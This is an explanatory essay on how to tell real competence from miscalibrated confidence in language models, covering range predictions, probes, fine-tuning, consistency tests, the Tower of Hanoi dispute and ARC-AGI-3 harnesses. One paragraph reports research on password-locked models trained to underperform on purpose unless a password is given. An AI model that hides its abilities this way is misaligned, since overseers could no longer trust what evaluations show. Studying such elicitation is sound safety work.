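### Predicting how well an algorithm will do

Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026), in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, measured stated confidence on a less usual task, asking eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to predict how well four algorithms would do on 13 datasets. The algorithms try to infer from data which variables influence which others. For each of four performance measures, the model gave a range, and the researchers checked whether that range contained the algorithm's average result over 100 runs.

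The models' ranges contained the average 15.9% of the time, compared with 36.5% for randomly chosen ranges. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model to beat the random ranges, with 39.4%. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that the models know facts about algorithms but cannot predict how the algorithms will perform.

The comparison with random ranges is less damaging than it appears, because random ranges are wide. On a scale from 0 to 1, a range between two random points contains a value m with probability 2m(1 − m), which is 50% when m is in the middle. A range covering the whole scale would always be right but useless, so coverage needs to be judged together with width. Coverage also needs a target, such as 90%, to measure calibration, and the study's coverage score has none. The researchers also averaged each model's ranges over three versions of the question, so some of the scored ranges may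 not match any that the model gave.

Venkatesh and colleagues report that the models' ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the true confidence intervals and still missed. Some extra width would be reasonable if a model was predicting the result of a single run, because the range that covers 95% of individual runs is about ten times as wide as a 95% confidence interval for the average of 100 runs.

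15.9% is still a poor result, because ranges that miss about five times out of six are of little use to someone choosing an algorithm.

The evidence that the models relied on memorised results is weaker. Average coverage was 17.7% on well-known datasets and 11.7% on four new artificial ones, as one would expect if familiarity helped. But Claude Opus 4.6 did better on the new datasets (47%) than on the well-known ones (36%). Venkatesh and colleagues still attribute its results to memory, because its coverage for the algorithm with the most published results fell from 17 of 36 ranges on the well-known datasets to 5 of 16 on the new ones. That difference could easily be due to chance.

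### Knowledge of the question or of the model

A signal that predicts a model's errors may reflect how hard a question is for any model rather than self-knowledge. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They compared two models of about equal ability that had learned from different text. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, so part of the signal was specific to the model.

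A model's stated confidence may also fail to reflect its internal signals. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure that it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for names about which it had got every fact wrong. Turning up the known-name and unknown-name features changed these answers only slightly. In another experiment, they found a feature that predicted which of a related Gemma model's answers would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.732. They selected and tested this feature on the same kinds of question, about films, cities and songs, so the result is weak evidence that it would work on other subjects. They caution that recognising names may not imply any other form of self-knowledge.

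Signals of what a model knows can partly carry over to new tasks. Nguyen and colleagues report that their classifier also improved decisions on benchmarks it was not trained on. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it would answer trivia questions correctly. Its predictions also helped identify which arithmetic, programming and story-completion questions it could answer, but they were poorly calibrated on those tasks.

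Poor calibration matters even if the ranking is right. Suppose a model predicts an 80% success rate on both trivia and arithmetic, but its true rate is 80% on trivia and only 50% on arithmetic. If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses three and abstaining scores zero, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. Based on its predictions, it would answer both kinds of question, gaining an average of 0.2 points on each trivia question and losing an average of one point on each arithmetic question.

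## How to tell missing competence from misplaced confidence

Correcting a model's confidence does not make the model better at its task. Suppose a two-class classifier gets 600 of 1,000 shifted pictures right, with an average confidence of 95%. Temperature scaling can bring that average down to 60%. If every answer had a confidence of 95%, the gap between the logits would be ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94. A confidence of 60% needs a gap of ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41, so temperature scaling would divide all the logits by about 7.3. The classifier would still give the same answers, and the same 400 would be wrong.

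Abstaining can remove errors, but only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. The table shows the results for the remaining pictures if confidence varies and the classifier abstains on the 400 where it is lowest.

| Errors among the 400 least confident answers | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (perfect ranking) | 600 | 0 | 0% |
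| 300 | 500 | 100 | 17% |
| 160 (random ranking) | 360 | 240 | 40% |

With two classes, temperature scaling keeps the confidences in the same order, so it does not change these figures. Even with a perfect ranking, someone else has to classify the other 400 pictures. Conversely, a classifier that got all 1,000 pictures right at 60% confidence would answer none of them with an 80% threshold.

### A test for each fault

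The table lists four possible faults, following the path of a prediction from the network's features to the answer and its confidence.

| Fault | Test | Result that points to the fault | What the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network has not encoded the rule | Fit a probe to the activations, or fine-tune on a few examples | Neither produces right answers on new cases | The information is in a form or layer that the probe missed, or the fine-tuning was poor |
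| The network has encoded the rule but does not use it | Change the core cue and the spurious cue separately, then refit the last layer | Answers follow the spurious cue until the refit | The refitted layer learned the task from its own examples, using features meant for something else |
| The network uses the rule, but something blocks the answer | Keep the problem and change the answer format, length limit or tools | Right answers appear | The new version is an easier problem, or the tool does the work |
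| The answer is wrong and confidence gives no warning | Compare the confidence of right and wrong answers on shifted inputs | Wrong answers are as confident as right ones | Another measure of confidence would have given a warning |

A success in one row can rule out the faults in the rows above it. If a model solves unfamiliar problems once it has room for a longer answer, it must have encoded the rule and used it. A failure is much less informative, because several faults can occur together. For example, a model that lacks a rule may also be badly overconfident.

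*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* contains examples of several of these faults. Its problems describe a line of people through shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then ask whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. On short lines, probes could read the right answer from the activations of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, even though its answers favoured one of the two options. This suggests the model encoded the answer without using it properly. On longer lines, the probes were less accurate on reworded problems, but they covered only one layer and one position, so the answer might have been available elsewhere.

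A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 87% of the original problems with a chain of thought of up to 24,000 tokens. It got every problem it finished right and ran out of tokens on the rest. The unfinished problems may have been the hardest, so it might not have solved all of them with a higher limit, but raising the limit would test this.

The fourth test depends on which confidence signal the researchers choose. A model's stated confidence may be useless even when its activations contain evidence that it could be wrong, such as the features that distinguish known names from unknown ones.

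### Fine-tuning can teach a skill as well as reveal it

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning could recover skills they knew a model had. They trained language models to do a task badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the skill without the password. So if careful fine-tuning on good examples doesn't improve a model's performance, that is some evidence that the skill is missing.

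A success is harder to interpret, because a network can learn some rules from very few examples. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) studied a small language model that failed on some patterns of English grammar. The test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of similar sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

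The model scored below 50% on nine patterns, and 20.9% on one of them. That pattern concerns which part of a sentence the word "only" applies to. For example, "Only the pupils whom Anna taught have ever won" is grammatical, but "The pupils whom only Anna taught have ever won" is not. A score that far below chance suggests that the model was following a wrong rule, such as favoring sentences in which "only" is close to "ever".

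Renduchintala and Bhatia then trained new models from scratch, replacing 1% of the training text with stories and articles that included one of the nine patterns. Each model saw about 3,000 sentences with its pattern. Scores rose for eight of the nine patterns, and the pattern with "only" reached 69.4%. Replacing 1% of the text with other artificial writing did not have this effect, so the sentences with the pattern must have caused the improvement.

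Six of the nine patterns ended above 50%, but two of them reached only about 52%. With 1,000 pairs for each pattern, the standard error near 50% is 1.6 points, so those two models may still have been guessing, and "repaired" would be too strong a word for their gains. One pattern, which depends on a distant noun with another noun in between, did not improve.

The gains show that a network of this design can learn most of the patterns if its training text contains enough examples. They don't show that the original model had already learned the patterns but failed to apply them, because the improved models were new ones. Training on about 30 sentences, each shown 20 times, raised accuracy on one pattern from 37.2% to 72.3%. A model can therefore learn a rule from so few examples that an observer might think it had already learned the rule before seeing them.

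One safeguard is to give the same examples to a similar network that certainly lacks the skill. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested last-layer retraining, they also trained a whole network from scratch on the same small balanced set, and it did much worse.

The choice of training method also matters. In the test about people in a line, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on the right answers, raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy to 100% on the relations it trained on but hardly improved it on "in front of" and "behind", which were left out of training. Reinforcement learning on the same model raised its accuracy on those held-out words from 55.6% to 81.2%. Someone who had tried only supervised fine-tuning might have concluded that the model could not do better. But the two methods used different data and amounts of training, and reinforcement learning may have taught the model something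 new.

### Fair comparisons and consistent answers

Some researchers worry most about tests that understate a system's ability. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Chaz Firestone (2020) argues that a difference in scores between people and machines is meaningful only if both faced comparable limits and the same task. One of his main examples is the adversarial image, an image designed to make a network give a wrong label. Some of these images contain changes too fine for the human eye to see, so the network's error partly reflects its sharper input. A person who could see the changes might also respond to them.

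Other adversarial images look like abstract patterns to people, but a network classifies them as a particular object. People seem not to make this mistake, but they are usually saying what an image is, not guessing what a machine would label it. When experimenters asked volunteers to make that guess, the volunteers picked the network's label well above chance. They could see the resemblance, although they would not have called the pattern a real object.

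Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf apply a similar argument to language models. They describe several obstacles that can hide a model's competence. A test may add an extra demand, such as asking the model to judge in words whether a sentence is grammatical instead of comparing the probabilities of two sentences. It may also allow too few tokens for the necessary steps, or another process in the network may interfere, as memorisation does before grokking. They also warn against dismissing a reliable method merely because people would solve the problem differently.

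Practice before a test can affect the result as much as the test itself. Andrew Lampinen (2022) re-examined research in which people had seemed better than language models at handling nested clauses. Only the people had received instructions and practice. With a few examples in the prompt, a large model did at least as well as the people.

Other researchers worry more about tests that make a system look more competent than it is. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of them. If language models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they can answer those questions correctly without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a Potemkin, after the fake villages of legend.

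"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After a correct definition, they still misclassified examples about 55% as often as random guessing would, and they also made many errors when producing or editing examples. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a line that broke it, and then correctly judged that the line did not rhyme.

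These results are good evidence that a correct definition is a less reliable sign of understanding in a model than in a person. They are weaker evidence that the models lacked the concepts altogether, because the models made far fewer errors than guessing would produce. Some tasks also added demands of the kind Millière and Rathkopf describe. For instance, rhyme depends on sound, but a language model receives only written tokens. But GPT-4o correctly judged its own line, so it had some information about the rhyme that it had not used when writing.

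The paired questions about people in a line make consistency an explicit requirement. If C₀ is 1 when a model answers the original version correctly and C₁ is 1 when it answers an equivalent version correctly, competence on that problem requires

C₀ = C₁ = 1.

An equivalent version of a question about people in a line might replace "Amy is in front of Bob" with "Bob is behind Amy". With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original versions correctly. Among pairs of original and equivalent versions where both answers were usable, it got both right in 56.8%, both wrong in about 10.5%, and exactly one right in 32.7%.

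GPT-4.1's success on one version of a pair was only weakly related to its success on the other. Its accuracy was 77.5% on the original versions and averaged about 73% over both, which implies about 69% on the reworded ones. If success on the two versions were unrelated, the model would still get both right in 0.775 × 0.69 ≈ 53% of pairs, and the actual figure is only slightly higher.

Accuracy can hide this kind of instability. Across all line lengths, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original versions and 72.0% on the reworded ones, but it got 278 problems right only in the original wording and 314 only in the new one. Changing the words to "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's average accuracy on the original versions across all lengths from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of those questions, although "yes" was right for half of them.

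Consistency isn't enough, since a model that always answers "yes" can be perfectly consistent. In another Qwen model, switching off a few of the components that pass information between tokens raised consistency from 81% to 93%, but accuracy fell. The condition above therefore requires both answers to be right.

Taken literally, the condition is too strict for any system that occasionally slips. The main test has nine line lengths with 200 pairs each, for a total of 3,600 answers. A model that slipped once in 1,000 answers would have only a 0.999³⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7% chance of getting them all right, and most people would do much worse. How accuracy changes with length and wording is more informative than whether a model passes.

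Passing would not prove competence either, because the question is always about the two people at the ends of the line. The person at the front is never behind anyone, so a model can get the answer from a single statement about that person, without working out the order of the others.

GPT-5.4's results support both groups of researchers. Its failures without a chain of thought mostly reflected the test conditions, since they nearly disappeared with more reasoning. But in a separate test with 2,048 people, it got 94% of the original versions right at high reasoning effort and only 65% of the reworded ones. No answer was cut short, and the model wrote slightly more reasoning for the reworded problems, so neither a length limit nor less reasoning explains the drop. That test also presented the problems differently, so greater length may not be the only cause.

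### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

A 2025 dispute shows how much can depend on the test conditions. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that could be made larger without changing the rules. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg in between and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move.

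The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write fewer reasoning tokens, though still well below their token limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limits in following exact procedures.

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Alex Lawsen wrote with the language model Claude Opus and later described as a joke that contained errors. It made two serious objections. The first was that a list of moves soon becomes too long for a model's output, and that some outputs broke off with an explanation that the model was avoiding a very long answer. The second was that some of the puzzles had no solution.

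To test the objection about length, the table compares the number of tokens needed to list every move, assuming 10 per move, with the experiments' limit of about 64,000. It also shows how often a model would produce a perfect list if it got each move right 99.5% of the time.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
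| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0% |

The limit makes 13 discs impossible, but it doesn't explain the collapse at around eight to ten discs. A better explanation is that one wrong move spoils the whole list, so a model can follow the rule almost all the time and still score close to zero (last column). A trained tendency to keep answers short could also contribute.

Lawsen also asked models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and they succeeded. This shows that the output format blocked at least some answers. But the program appears in many textbooks, so a model could write it from memory without being able to carry out the procedure.

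The objection about unsolvable puzzles concerns River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot cross if the boat holds only three people. The experiment still counted every answer to those puzzles as wrong, including "there is no solution", so the scores of zero don't measure the models' ability.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the models could solve puzzles with more than 100 pairs. When they let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removes the problem of length, the models still struggled at around eight discs.

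The models therefore failed the two puzzles for different reasons. In the Tower of Hanoi, they could state the rule but carried it out unreliably, and the output limit was only part of the problem. In River Crossing, the test caused the failures on large puzzles. But in the original experiment, models also failed on a version with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seldom got past the fourth move of this version, although it could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that this version of River Crossing is rare in training text, which would fit McCoy and colleagues' results on rare tasks.

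In 2026, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* still cited the Apple experiment to support doubts about reasoning models, without mentioning the unsolvable puzzles. The article was mainly about a newer test that led to a similar argument.

### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games that people designed for it. A player receives no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number that people needed. At least two people without special training solved each game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48%.

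The first models scored very low on ARC-AGI-3, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026), ARC Prize used coding agents to compare the models' written reasoning in 160 recorded games with the correct strategies, and people checked the findings.

The models often mistook a new game for a familiar one, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. It used its actions trying to operate controls that the game did not have. This resembles a shortcut because a familiar appearance led to the wrong rule.

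The models could also win for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions, although its written reasoning treated a click as a way to teleport the character. The game is actually about matching and pushing shapes. The first level happened to be solvable with the wrong theory, but the second was not, and Opus 4.7 never recovered. (GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a separate run, because it did not show its reasoning in the standard test.)

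These recordings seem to show that the models lack the ability to work out new rules, but agentic systems also depend on a harness, which *Agentic Large Language Models* defines as the code that wraps around a model and controls how it is called. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not to the plans behind those moves. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

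OpenAI changed the test harness to keep the model's reasoning and to summarize the messages that the old harness dropped. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The model and the games were the same, so the old harness must have blocked part of what the model could do. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a larger effect with a newer model.

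According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific features keeps comparisons between models fair. That is a good reason to use the same setup for every model, but a weaker one for comparing the scores with people's, because human players remember their plans from one move to the next.

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long records. Both sets of scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish.

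| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The two scores that attracted the most attention, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, but the harness made a large difference at every level. The Provider Adapter only lets the model keep its own earlier work and contains no information about the games, so Astra must have found the rules itself. Its lower scores in the Standard harness therefore reflect trouble keeping track of what it had learned more than an inability to learn it. ARC Prize considers note-taking part of the task and thinks a future system with general intelligence should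 succeed in the Standard harness too.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and that TNW had made the same comparison. The standard scores measure progress between models more fairly. They rose from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 62.7% for Astra in about four months, so the harness does not explain the whole improvement.

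Two explanations remain for the rest. Astra may be better at working out unfamiliar rules, or the public examples may have made games of this type more familiar. How it played supports the first explanation. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. It also wrote compact notes on each game's objects, controls and rules. A memorised strategy would rarely work so well on hidden games, although practice on similar games could have taught Astra how to explore them. ARC Prize cautions that the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most real situations, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

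The scores don't measure confidence. Opus 4.7's false theory about clicking suggests that winning a level can strengthen a model's mistaken idea instead of leading the model to check it. Researchers could test this directly by asking a model to predict the effect of each action and state its confidence, then comparing its confidence with its accuracy over many actions.

By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed several other models at or near a perfect score: GPT-6.2 (100%), Gemini 4 Carbon (99.09%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (97.72%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%, although it reached 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older test with static puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses, so a gap between two models there may be partly due to the harness.
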